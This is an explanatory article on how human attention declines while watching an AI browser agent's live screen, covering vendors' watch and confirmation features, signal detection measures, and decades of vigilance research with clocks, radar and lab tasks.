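# Vigilance decrement in people watching an AI agent's live browser screen

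## Live browser views and the job of watching them

A browser agent is an AI system that opens web pages, clicks buttons and types into forms to carry out a task a person has described in ordinary language. Some of these products stream a live view of the browser as the agent works and leave it to the user to notice a mistake and stop the agent. Psychologists have studied this sort of watching since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth asked people to follow a pointer stepping round a blank dial and report its rare double jumps. They define vigilance as sustained attention to a source of events in order to detect the rare ones that matter. The vigilance decrement is the tendency to detect fewer of these events, or respond to them more slowly, as a watch goes on.

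Very little of that research involved AI agents, so most of what is known about people watching a browser agent is inferred from studies of radar operators, inspectors and laboratory volunteers. Companies' documents and journalists' trials describe what the agent products show and when they stop for the user. The methods for measuring how well someone keeps watch come from psychology and are decades older than the products.

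### One session, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent in its chat box to book a hotel room in Porto for two nights from Friday 12 March 2027. Some products first show the user a plan, which in this example still has the right date. *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Google's help page for the agent built into Chrome, tells users to check that the plan matches their request and then click a start button.

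From here the agent works in a loop. Software captures a screenshot of the page, and the model uses the image and the request to produce an action, such as clicking a particular spot or typing a line of text. The browser carries out the action, and a screenshot of the changed page starts the next round. OpenAI trained the model behind Operator, its first browser agent, to use the same buttons, menus and text fields as people, according to its *Computer-Using Agent* (2025). OpenAI notes in *ChatGPT agent*, its help page for Operator's successor, that screenshots also help the agent change course when a step goes wrong.

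The agent opens the calendar on the hotel site, clicks the forward arrow once too often and selects 12 to 14 April. The dates are valid, so the site accepts them and returns a list of rooms at plausible prices. The agent sorts the list, opens a hotel, picks a room and fills in the guest's name. None of these pages looks broken. The dates are wrong only because the user asked for different ones, and after the calendar closes they appear on screen only as a few characters of small type.

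Operator opened its own browser and let the user watch live as it clicked and typed, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025). Willison's *Introducing Operator* noted that the layout, with a chat panel to the left of the visible browser, resembled a demonstration that the AI company Anthropic had released the previous October.

A user who spots "April" can interrupt the agent and correct it in the chat, or do a takeover, which means stopping the agent and operating the browser directly. At Operator's launch, OpenAI promised that users could take back control at any point, and it built the agent to hand over control for logins and payment details, according to Axios' *OpenAI's new Operator will do web tasks for you* (2025). With ChatGPT agent, OpenAI stopped capturing screenshots while the user was in control, to keep passwords out of the record.

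Mundane technical faults can prevent a user from taking over the browser. Voorhees (2026), in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, described taking over on an iPhone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to screen out bots. On some other attempts, the product displayed a takeover prompt, but a frozen interface made takeover impossible.

The last chance to correct a mistake usually comes when the agent pauses for confirmation just before booking a room. A correction then takes a minute, but after a non-refundable booking it costs the price of the room.

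### Watch mode and the Operator error count

OpenAI released Operator as a research preview on 23 January 2025 and described its safeguards the same day in the *Operator System Card* (2025). The company had trained the agent to refuse some high-risk tasks, such as banking transactions, and to ask for confirmation before actions with outside effects, such as sending an email. For certain websites it added watch mode, which paused Operator if the user became inactive or navigated away from the page. In the card's example, the user sees a warning that Gmail handles sensitive data, a suggestion to enlarge the browser view, and a choice between keeping the task paused and monitoring it.

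The rule checks for activity and an open page, which may not ensure that the user is paying attention. In its account of watch mode in the card, OpenAI does not report how many mistakes supervising users caught.

The card does contain a count of the mistakes there were to catch. OpenAI ran the model, without safeguards, on 100 prompts resembling tasks that it expected people to bring, such as purchases and email management. It found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed 8 of them within a few minutes. The other 5 were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

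- an email to the wrong recipient
- two bulk removals of email labels
- a medication reminder with the wrong date
- the wrong item in a food delivery order

The medication reminder is close kin to the April hotel booking: a well-formed entry in a working form, with the wrong day in it.

These figures describe an early 2025 model with its protections switched off, so they don't give the error rate of a current agent. The rate of 13 in 100 was also per task. A task takes many clicks and keystrokes, so the share of individual actions that went wrong was lower, and individual actions are what a person at the live view has to judge.

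OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced risk by about 90%. On a separate set of 607 tasks, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it. Some consequential actions therefore went ahead without confirmation, and for those a watching user was one of the remaining defences.

### What the products show now

When OpenAI (2025) moved Operator to its newer o3 model in May of that year, it still required watch mode on high-risk sites such as email, and it measured a confirmation rate of 94% on the earlier test. Two months later, the company folded Operator into ChatGPT agent, according to an update to *Introducing Operator* (2025). Watch mode then became more persistent, staying on for the rest of the run once ChatGPT agent had used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI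 also warned that it might revisit this arrangement as it worked on other safeguards and learned from real use.

OpenAI has since retired ChatGPT agent. Its help page still contains the old text on watch mode, under a notice that the agent is no longer available and a pointer to a newer cloud browser. OpenAI also wound down Atlas, its standalone browser. It announced the decision on 9 July 2026 in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), alongside the launch of ChatGPT Work, an agent for long tasks. It scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*.

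The cloud browser runs on a remote computer and, unlike watch mode, keeps working after the user closes the conversation or turns off the phone. The current version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* tells users to follow progress in the conversation and to check screenshots and confirmation requests, but it does not require them to watch. Users who want control can ask for a link to the browser. The agent pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or approval for something hard to reverse, and OpenAI gives confirming a booking as an example. An earlier version of the page listed the date among the details to check before approving. OpenAI also advises users to stop the task if ChatGPT uses incorrect information, which assumes someone is looking.

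Live viewing remains more clearly available on the desktop. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser in which the user and ChatGPT work from the same page and the user can follow each step. ChatGPT can also open beside a page in the user's own Chrome browser and fill out a form there, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. In *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*, Rijo (2026) reported in October that the Work mode could also send messages and download files in open tabs.

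Anthropic's agent, Claude in Chrome, also works in the user's browser, with a side panel next to the page and a coloured group for the tabs it is using. It keeps working when the user switches tabs, provided Chrome stays open, and sends a notification when it needs permission or finishes. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* presents this as a way to focus on other work. How much the user has to look at depends on the permission mode. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a manual mode, in which the user approves either a plan or each action depending on the version of the panel, and a mode that skips approvals altogether. Automatic approval, the default in the newer side panel, falls between the two. The software screens every action for safety and pauses only when it needs the user.

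That screening looks for dangers such as prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page to hijack the agent) and data theft, so it is not designed to catch a hotel search for the wrong month. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists sudden changes of topic, unexpected websites and requests for sensitive information as warning signs for users, but an agent that has picked April shows none of them. Claude is not allowed to make purchases in any mode, so in the Porto example the user would have to make the payment and would get another chance to check the dates. The rule applies less clearly to a room reserved without prepayment.

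Google relies most heavily on the user to watch the agent. When the agent launched in January, 9to5Google (2026) described a glow around its tab and a side panel listing each step. The user can visit other sites while it works. The agent may require the user to take over before it finalises a payment, and it aims to ask for confirmation before it submits a form or schedules an event. Yet Google calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk" and holds users responsible for the agent's mistakes. It also allows subscribers on its top plan up to 200 multi-step requests a day, which is hard to reconcile with watching each one closely. McNeal (2026), in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, reported on 4 December that Google had extended the feature to a cheaper subscription in the United States and India.

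In 2025, OpenAI required users to watch Operator on some sites for it to continue. In their current help pages, all three companies mostly recommend watching instead of requiring it. Users approve actions at chosen moments and can look away in between. A person who follows the advice to watch an important task still has to monitor the same screen for errors such as the wrong date.

### Measuring a watcher

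A vigilance decrement is a decline in performance over a single watch. Someone who misses three in ten errors throughout the watch detects errors poorly but shows no decrement. Researchers therefore track performance against time on task, which is how long the person has been watching without a break. Slower detection also counts as a decline. A user who notices a booking error ten seconds late may see it only after the booking has gone through.

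Counting missed errors is not enough, though, because a watcher can catch every error by stopping the agent at every step. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, deals with this by sorting each judgement into one of four outcomes. In the hotel example, the watcher judges a screen showing the dates.

| | The dates are wrong | The dates are right |
|---|---|---|
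| **User stops the agent** | Hit | False alarm |
| **User lets it continue** | Miss | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H = hits / (hits + misses), is the share of real errors that the watcher reports. The false alarm rate, F = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections), is the share of correct events that the watcher reports as errors.

The theory assumes that each event gives the watcher some amount of evidence that something is wrong. This amount follows a bell curve for correct events and a second bell curve, of the same width but shifted upward, for errors. The watcher reports an error whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. It measures how well the watcher tells errors from correct events, regardless of how readily they report errors. The criterion, c, is the position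 of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A watcher with a higher c needs more evidence before reporting an error.

Both numbers come out of the two rates. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the area below it, so that z(0.5) is 0 and smaller proportions give negative values. Measured from the midpoint, the error curve has its centre at d′/2 and the other curve at −d′/2. It follows that z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives sensitivity, and adding them gives the criterion:

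d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

In an invented test, users judge 100 screens with wrong dates and 1,000 with right ones. They stop the agent on 85 of the wrong screens and 50 of the right ones, so the hit rate H is 0.85 and the false alarm rate F is 0.05. Their z values are about 1.04 and −1.64. Sensitivity is therefore 1.04 + 1.64, about 2.68, and the criterion is −½(1.04 − 1.64), about 0.30. These users discriminate well and lean slightly towards letting the agent carry on. A 5% false alarm rate is still a nuisance, because it means two needless stops on average over 40 correct screens.

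After a long watch, the hit rate might drop to 0.70. If the false alarm rate has also dropped, to about 0.016, then d′ is unchanged at 2.68 and c has risen to about 0.82. The users can still tell right dates from wrong ones as well as before, but they are more reluctant to intervene. If the false alarm rate has instead risen to about 0.13, then c is still 0.30 and d′ has fallen to about 1.66, which means the users have become worse at telling right dates from wrong ones. The two cases call for different remedies, and users of the hit rate alone cannot tell which one they have.

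Calculating a meaningful d′ requires many events. A session with one hotel booking and one wrong date gives a hit rate of either 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. Researchers therefore pool many judgements, and if a rate is still 0 or 1, they commonly add half an event to each cell of the table before calculating. To study people watching agents, they would also have to define an event, since the wrong date stays on screen across several pages and the user can catch it on any of them.

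## How fast detection falls with time on watch

Mackworth's clock test avoids the problem of deciding what counts as an event, because every pointer movement is one. Psychologists also got their first measured curve of detection against time on task from this test. Later researchers drew similar curves for flashing lights, swinging pointers and radar screens, but apparently not for people watching a browser agent. Any conclusion about watching agents is therefore an inference from much simpler displays.

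### The clock test

During the Second World War, British aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, which appeared on airborne radar as small blips. The radar observers were well trained and had obvious reasons to stay alert, yet they missed more blips as a watch went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Research Council book. In 1943, Mackworth was commissioned to find out why (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). He examined the observers' working conditions and then reproduced the monotony in a laboratory.

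Participants watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white face, one step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and they had to report this double jump. The double jumps came at irregular intervals, so participants had to watch continuously. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* (2022), reports 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 in half an hour. Both figures can be right if each half hour included ten minutes with no double jumps. On the half-hour figure, the pointer moved about 1,800 times for every 12 double jumps, so the prevalence of signals (their share of all events) was about 0.7%. The event rate, or number of events to judge per minute, was 60.

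*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy in the two-hour version of the test fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes and then declined more gradually. Shalev also places the sharp drop at around half an hour, but describes performance as staying low afterwards. With 12 double jumps in each half hour, a ten-point drop is little more than one extra miss per person. Even one miss could matter to a radar observer, who might get only one blip in a whole patrol.

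### When the loss comes

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, complained that many researchers averaged their results over blocks of 10 to 30 minutes, which blurred the steepest part of the decline in detection. He pooled 37 studies from the previous two decades to find out how detection depends on time on task. He included only the simplest studies, which used one type of visual signal in a small, known area, so participants knew where it would appear but not when.

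When Teichner plotted the results together, they looked randomly scattered. Grouping the studies by signal rate, signal duration or event rate helped little, and a pattern appeared only when he grouped them by how well people detected signals at the start. Few researchers had measured this properly, so he used the highest detection rate each study reported in the first 30 minutes. He then drew a curve through each group by eye. On average, detection fell by 10 percentage points. Half of that loss came within 15 minutes, almost all of it by 35 minutes, and the rest within the hour. *Vigilance and Target Detection* gives much the same timing for his better-known 1974 review, with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes and the full loss reached after 20 to 35 minutes.

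These numbers are well known but rough. Teichner used the best of several early scores as his starting point, which builds in some decline because the best of several scores tends to be higher than the ones that follow, even if the watcher hasn't changed. He expected large errors in these starting values. He also smoothed the curves so that they ran parallel. Before the smoothing, studies that started between 90% and 99% seemed to level off at about 70%, while those that started between 30% and 39% showed no decline. About half the studies lost more than ten points.

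Losses tended to be larger on displays that kept the eyes moving, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes as well as failing vigilance. He left one task out of the average because its losses were so large. In that task, people watched a continuously sweeping clock hand for a brief pause. Performance held up nearly as well as on other tasks when the pause lasted 0.6 or 0.8 seconds, but shorter pauses led to very large losses. A browser agent's screen also keeps the eyes moving, but a wrong date stays visible for far longer than a fraction of a second.

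Later researchers have often fitted the decline with an exponential function. Hod (2026), in *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks*, cites work by Giambra and Quilter from 1987 as evidence that performance on some monotonous tasks falls in this way. In the version that flattens out, detection covers a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to its final level in each minute. If D₀ is the detection rate at the start, D∞ the level at which it settles and k the speed of the fall, the rate after t minutes is

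D(t) = D∞ + (D₀ − D∞)e^(−kt)

Teichner's halfway point of 15 minutes corresponds to k = ln 2 / 15, or about 0.046 per minute. A watcher whose detection rate starts at 85% and settles at 75% would be at 80% after 15 minutes, 77.5% after 30 and 75.6% after an hour. Three quarters of the loss occurs in the first half hour. Teichner's curve flattened slightly sooner.

The closest result from people working with agents is in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents' work, though it compares performance by the order of tasks instead of time on watch. Some tasks contained a silent defect, an error that was not apparent on the surface. Participants resolved 12 of 24 defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The counts are small, but a single success seems to have undone most of the extra care that a failure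 had prompted, a much quicker change than any in Teichner's curves.

### Slower responses

Detection rates don't distinguish prompt reports from late ones, so some researchers also measure response time. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes an early experiment in which participants watched a Mackworth clock for double jumps and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. As an uninterrupted watch went on, they caught fewer double jumps and responded more slowly to the flashes. During the watch, they were also best at catching double jumps and avoiding false reports when they responded quickly to the flashes. A review of the early studies concluded that slower responses and missed signals are signs of the same change in the watcher.

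Response times can reveal a decline even in people who still notice every signal. They also matter in themselves when a person is watching an agent, because the person has to respond before the agent's next click. Laboratory tests usually have no such deadline, and a late button press may still count as a hit.

Suppose an agent leaves a page six seconds after loading it, and its next click does the harm. In this invented example, a user at the start of a session notices 80% of the errors and reacts in time to 90% of those, so they stop 72% of errors. Half an hour later, they still notice 80% but react in time to only 70% of those, so they stop 56%. The ordinary hit rate would miss this decline because it counts every error the user notices, even those they notice too late to stop. Within the six seconds, the user also has to read the date, remember the request and find the stop button, which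 takes longer than pressing a key when a light flashes.

Slower detection does less harm when the user has more time to intervene. A user who notices the wrong Porto dates on the third page instead of the first loses only a minute. If the agent pauses for confirmation, the user has no deadline, but the pause doesn't help a user who has stopped reading the details.

### An average over different people

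The classic curve is an average over watchers as well as over time. Hemmerich and colleagues note that exponential curves often fit a group's results but rarely an individual's. Averaging can create a smooth curve that no single person follows. For example, ten people might each catch every signal up to some moment and only half of them afterwards. If those moments are scattered through the watch, with most of them early, the group's detection rate will fall gradually and level off as Teichner's curve does, even though each person's performance dropped in one step. A designer who read the average as a forecast for one user would expect a gradual decline, when the user might be fine for 20 minutes and then abruptly much worse.

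Some differences between people are lasting. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) cites a study of ten thousand participants in which sustained attention peaked in young adulthood and then gradually declined. Even people at that peak got worse during a watch. Among lifeguards, working memory and experience affected how far detection fell, but did not prevent the fall. Gizmodo describes an odd exception, a participant who got an unheard-of score and years later revealed he had found a trick.

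People overseeing agents also seem to differ in ways that make them hard to monitor. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who detected a defect tended to spend longer on the task and pause more without typing. Physiological measurements varied widely between participants but differed little between good and bad oversight by the same person. Software meant to detect failing attention might therefore have to learn each user's habits first.

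### Whether the decline is inevitable

Trained lifeguards become markedly worse at detecting drowning swimmers within ten minutes of continuous watching. Sharpe and Tyndall cite this in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) to argue that perfect vigilance is impossible for humans. They also cite neuroscience findings that attention rises and falls several times a second, and that brain networks involved in mind-wandering also support useful functions such as memory.

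The neuroscience supports a weaker conclusion than the lifeguard results do. If attention lapses as often in the first minute as in the sixtieth, a watcher will miss some errors throughout but show no decrement. For detection to decline, something has to change with time on task. Sharpe and Tyndall discuss possible causes, including nerve cells that need periods of recovery, but we can't infer from the impossibility of perfect vigilance alone how much worse a watcher will be after half an hour.

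They acknowledge research in which elite soldiers stayed vigilant for longer than the usual limits and experienced meditators reduced their mind-wandering for extended periods. They argue that such people manage their attention unusually well but still have limits, and that their attention still fluctuates when measured closely. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that nobody attends perfectly. It leaves a similar gap for anyone deciding how long a person can usefully watch a screen, because better management of attention may be enough to extend that time.

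Sharpe and colleagues cite a review that found deterioration within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work. Its effect sizes often exceeded 0.70 in partial eta squared, which measures the variation linked to time as a share of that variation plus the unexplained remainder. When researchers test the same people throughout, this measure excludes stable differences between them, so a small loss that nearly everyone shares can produce a very high value. Sharpe and colleagues therefore go too far when they take these values to mean that time on task alone accounts for most of the variation in performance. They concede that whether attention has hard limits is still an open question, and that experience, feedback and task structure all affect the size of the decline.

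Several studies have found little or no decline. Teichner could find only two acceptable sets of data from simulated radar, the task that had prompted the research, and detection did not fall in either. One of them began with a detection rate below 40%, which left less room for a fall. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which people reading mammograms did not get worse at detecting signs of cancer over time. Klein and Feltmate point out that an influential 1963 experiment on the causes of the decrement did not produce the usual drop in hits.

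Results for complicated displays conflict. In experiments by Adams and colleagues, which *Vigilance and Target Detection* reviews, participants monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours with little or no decrement. They missed many signals, but at a steady rate. When Jerison asked people to monitor three displays, however, detection fell from the first signal onward. Practice may explain part of the difference. Fisk and Schneider trained participants for several hundred trials, until they could do one version of a task almost without effort. Performance on that version then held steady, while performance on a version that still required deliberate control declined. Few users will get hundreds of practice errors with a browser agent, and what they need to look for changes with every request, so effortless detection seems unlikely.

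Hemmerich and colleagues summarise an argument by Hancock, who doubts that the decrement is a natural failing. He calls it iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment, because researchers produce it by imposing an artificial watch on people. But wartime radar observers were missing submarines before Mackworth built his clock, which counts against the idea that laboratories created the problem. Hemmerich and colleagues also cite studies of automated driving in which drivers got worse at detecting critical events over time. The radar observers had not chosen their watch either, though, so Hancock could still be right that imposing a watch causes some of the decrement.

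In OpenAI's watch mode, the agent continued only if the user watched, whereas someone who follows a hotel booking because the trip matters to them has chosen to watch. The person who chose may well stay alert longer, but caring about the result or expecting trouble may not be enough to keep them alert. Mackworth gave some participants a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour, and warned them to expect more signals then. According to Shalev, this made no difference to their performance.

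## What changes in the watcher as detection falls

A watcher who catches fewer errors after half an hour may have become worse at telling errors from correct events (lower sensitivity), more reluctant to report one (a stricter criterion) or more prone to lapses, periods of not taking in the display at all. Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about which of these causes the decrement. Their experiments used clocks, flashes, words and numbers but not browser agents, so applying the results to a live browser view is an inference.

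### Three causes of the same fall

In the invented hotel test, the hit rate fell from 0.85 to 0.70, and the change in false alarms showed whether the watchers had adopted a stricter criterion or become less sensitive.

Lapses would lower the hit rate and the false alarm rate by the same factor if users reported nothing during them and otherwise performed exactly as before. If lapses take up a fraction λ of the watch, the hit rate is 0.85(1 − λ), which is 0.70 when λ is about 0.18. The false alarm rate then falls from 5% to about 4.1%.

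| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Calculated d′ | Calculated c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| **Stricter criterion only** | 70% | 1.6% | 2.68 | 0.82 |
| **Lower sensitivity only** | 70% | 13% | 1.66 | 0.30 |
| **Lapses only** | 70% | 4.1% | 2.26 | 0.61 |

The lower d′ and higher c in the bottom row are misleading. When these users are looking, they tell right dates from wrong ones as well as ever and are no more reluctant to speak up. Klein and Feltmate warn that a stretch without any responses is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with a loss of sensitivity. They credit Jerison and Pickett with suggesting in 1963 that watchers keep deciding whether to attend to the display. Even so, researchers in the following decades argued mostly about sensitivity and the criterion.

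### Too few false alarms to count

The three explanations differ in what happens to false alarms, so researchers need enough false alarms to tell the explanations apart. People watching an agent probably raise very few, because each one means interrupting work that was going well. If a user at first needlessly stops the agent on one correct screen in 1,000, and hits again fall from 85% to 70%, a stricter criterion alone would cut false alarms to about 0.16 per 1,000 correct screens. Lapses alone would cut them to about 0.8, and lower sensitivity alone would raise them to about 5. With 40 correct screens per session, about four in five sessions would have no false alarms even at the highest of these rates.

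The formulas also give wrong results when false alarms are this rare. If researchers record none either early or late in the watch, z(F) is the same both times, whatever small correction they add. The fall in hits lowers z(H) by 0.51, so d′ falls by 0.51 and c rises by about 0.26. If the true cause were a stricter criterion, d′ should have stayed the same and c should have risen by 0.51. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, consider this false-alarm floor a major limitation of the usual vigilance tasks.

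Some researchers measure sensitivity with A′ instead, which seems to need fewer assumptions about the bell curves. Klein and Feltmate cite simulations in which a shift in the criterion lowered A′ even though the simulated watcher's true sensitivity didn't change. Adding half an event to each count of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections before calculating gave more dependable results in those simulations, but it can't reveal a change in the false-alarm rate when watchers make no false alarms.

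### The first thirty years of the dispute

At a symposium in 1961, Donald Broadbent explained signal detection theory to other vigilance researchers and said he strongly suspected that people's criteria changed during a watch but d′ did not. The experiments he published with Margaret Gregory in 1963 were consistent with this, although hits did not fall in them.

Jane Mackworth and Taylor reached the opposite conclusion that year. Their participants watched for a brief pause in a sweeping clock hand and made enough false alarms to avoid a floor effect. Sensitivity fell as the watch went on, even in a forced-choice version, in which participants had to pick one of the alternatives and could not miss a signal merely by being reluctant to report it.

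Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965. A light flashed every 3.5 seconds, and participants judged whether each flash was slightly brighter than usual and whether they were sure. Sensitivity (d′) again held steady. Broadbent and Gregory suggested that it might fall only in tasks that require difficult sensory adjustments. Klein and Feltmate find this unconvincing because Mackworth and Taylor had seen sensitivity decline on both easy and hard versions of their task, and judging the flashes was moderately difficult.

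Mackworth's later experiments narrowed the disagreement. When the signals were brighter flashes, d′ fell if the flashes came quickly but not if they came slowly. It also fell on the sweeping clock but not on the jumping clock that Norman Mackworth had made famous. Teichner left the sweeping clock out of his average because its losses were so large, so it may be a poor guide to watching in general.

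Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed about 30 more studies in 1977. Observers' criteria regularly became stricter with time. Significant losses of sensitivity were uncommon, and when they occurred, d′ fell by about 20%. A 1995 meta-analysis then shifted opinion the other way by finding losses of sensitivity across a wide variety of tasks.

### Llamas and lobsters

In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that many of these losses could be products of the false-alarm floor. To test this, they showed participants a new word every 1.3 seconds, each for a fifth of a second, and asked them to respond only to four-legged animals such as "llama". Each block of 100 words contained 10 targets. For one group, the other 90 were ordinary words such as "phone". For the second group, 80 were ordinary words and 10 were lures, which were animals without four legs, such as "lobster",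 "canary" and, debatably, "walrus".

The lures tempted people into false alarms, which left room for the false alarm rate to fall. When the researchers counted responses to every word, both groups lost sensitivity and became stricter about what they called a target. When they compared only targets with lures, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity no longer fell. The loss of sensitivity in the first analysis apparently reflected a growing reluctance to respond rather than a poorer ability to tell targets from other words.

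Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, replied that the experiment no longer fitted the theory behind the calculation. A participant needs one threshold between ordinary words and lures and another between lures and targets. There are also three distances between the bell curves, and measuring only the one between lures and targets omits the other two. Fraulini and colleagues also objected that participants did the 12-minute task online, wherever and with whomever they liked.

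Their best point is that the floor on false alarms distorts c as well as d′. In the calculation above, c rose by only half as much as it should have. Researchers therefore can't tell from the ordinary figures whether sensitivity fell or stayed the same. Fraulini and colleagues accepted that stricter criteria contribute to the decrement, but pointed to the many studies in which sensitivity fell as well.

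The same five critics then repeated the experiment with 130 students in a laboratory (Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2018, *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?*). Hits again fell overall and responses slowed. The critics reproduced the original result with corrected measures designed for low false alarm rates, but not with the traditional ones, so the answer still depended on which formula a researcher chose. They also found a flaw in the design, since people in the lure group caught fewer real targets, which meant the lures did more than invite false alarms.

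### Separating the causes with curves

A watcher can change in at least four ways as detection falls. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, list sensitivity, the criterion, the frequency of lapses and the way people guess during a lapse. Hits and false alarms provide only two numbers, so no formula can recover all four quantities from them.

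McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, got round this by varying the strength of the signal. Plotting the share of events that people report against signal strength gives an S-shaped curve, which researchers can describe with the equation

P(report) = (1 − λ) Φ((x − k)/τ) + λg

x is the strength of the signal, k is the threshold for reporting it, and τ is the random error in the watcher's judgement. As before, λ is the share of events that fall in a lapse, and g is the chance that a lapsed watcher guesses "signal". Φ is the area of a standard bell curve below the value in brackets. A stricter criterion raises k and shifts the curve sideways. Poorer sensitivity raises τ and makes the curve less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because a person who isn't taking in the display misses even obvious signals. Any of the three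 problems could make a user overlook a small "April", but a user who lets the agent book a hotel in Paris probably wasn't taking in the page.

McCarley and Yamani compared the first and last parts of a watch by 99 young adults and found evidence for all three causes (a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses). The following year, Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez, in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, fitted curves to existing data from 553 people who had looked for an arrow slightly out of line with its neighbours. An earlier analysis of the data, using A′, had found a highly significant loss of sensitivity, but the curves showed a stricter criterion and more lapses, with no loss of sensitivity.

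Román-Caballero and colleagues suggested that McCarley and Yamani's participants lost sensitivity because they had to remember a standard, and their memory of it became less exact. In the arrow task, participants could compare the arrow with its neighbours on the screen. A user checking for 12 March also relies on memory, unless the original request is still in view. If this explanation is right, sensitivity may also fall when people watch an agent.

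Most later studies have found little sign of a loss of sensitivity. In a preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) attributed most of the decrement to stricter criteria and lapses. McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, set out to provoke a loss of sensitivity. They had 356 people judge the distance between two small marks in flickering visual noise, 40 times a minute. Criteria became stricter and lapses more frequent, but the evidence was decisively against any loss of sensitivity. Participants had to compare each distance with a set value, apparently from memory, so this result weakens the memory explanation. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study and concluded that its apparent loss of sensitivity came from fitting the wrong model.

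Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, used a different design to separate failures to respond from reluctance, without any curves. They showed images for either 1.64 or 2.04 seconds and asked participants to answer "short" or "long" every time, so a missing answer probably meant a lapse. Missing answers became more common, but they did not account for the fall in detection. Participants became less willing to answer "long", and d′ did not change significantly. This check would miss lapses in which someone kept pressing "short", but a large number of them should have lowered d′, as in the bottom row of the table.

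Studies that use the ordinary formula still report large losses of d′. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, d′ fell by 1.09 standard deviations over 18 minutes in participants without feedback and by 0.40 in those who received feedback on their performance. Lapses in attention also lower the calculated d′, so the feedback may have kept people attending without affecting their ability to discriminate.

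The experiment by Gyles and colleagues is the most like watching an agent, because its participants read meaningful figures. They acted as security officers, seeing four three-digit numbers every 1.5 seconds and reporting malicious activity when the numbers seemed to average above 500. Over 12 minutes, the estimated lapse rate of the 180 people analysed rose from about 5% to 7%. Their threshold for reporting did not change, possibly because the instructions had given them an exact figure to remember. Their judgements became slightly more accurate, and the hit rate barely changed.

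An agent's user also has an exact standard, the requested date, so perhaps the user's criterion would hold steady too. But a fifth of the screens in this experiment showed malicious activity, a far higher share than an agent's user is likely to face. Gyles and colleagues cite another number task in which at most 2% of events were signals, and hits fell by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six.

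### Why watchers change

According to resource depletion theory, detection falls because watching uses up mental resources faster than the watcher can replace them. This fits the finding that more demanding tasks often produce steeper declines. Fraulini and colleagues also cite studies in which blood flow to the brain slowed during a watch, and slowed more when the task put a heavier load on memory. These studies don't establish depletion as the cause, because blood flow might also slow when people stop trying. Depletion also doesn't obviously explain why the people reading security figures became more accurate. A supporter could answer that exhausted watchers lapse instead of discriminating less well, and Hemmerich and colleagues do attribute lapses to depletion. But the theory would then no longer predict a loss of sensitivity in particular, which would make it harder to test.

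Supporters of the mindlessness theory think that monotony leads a watcher with too little to do to start doing the task by routine. This would explain why people in one study performed worse on an easy task than on two tasks at once. But the theory fits poorly with how much effort watchers say the work takes. Participants in the security task rated their mental effort at about 80 out of 100.

Mind-wandering theory adds that the lost attention goes to the watcher's own thoughts. People report more off-task thinking as a watch goes on, and the average lapse rate in the security task, about 6%, was close to the rate at which participants in an earlier study said they were off task. But daydreaming alone would not make people who are still answering every question less willing to say "long". It also does not easily explain the decline in jumping spiders, whose responses follow a curve much like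 the human one, according to Klein and Feltmate.

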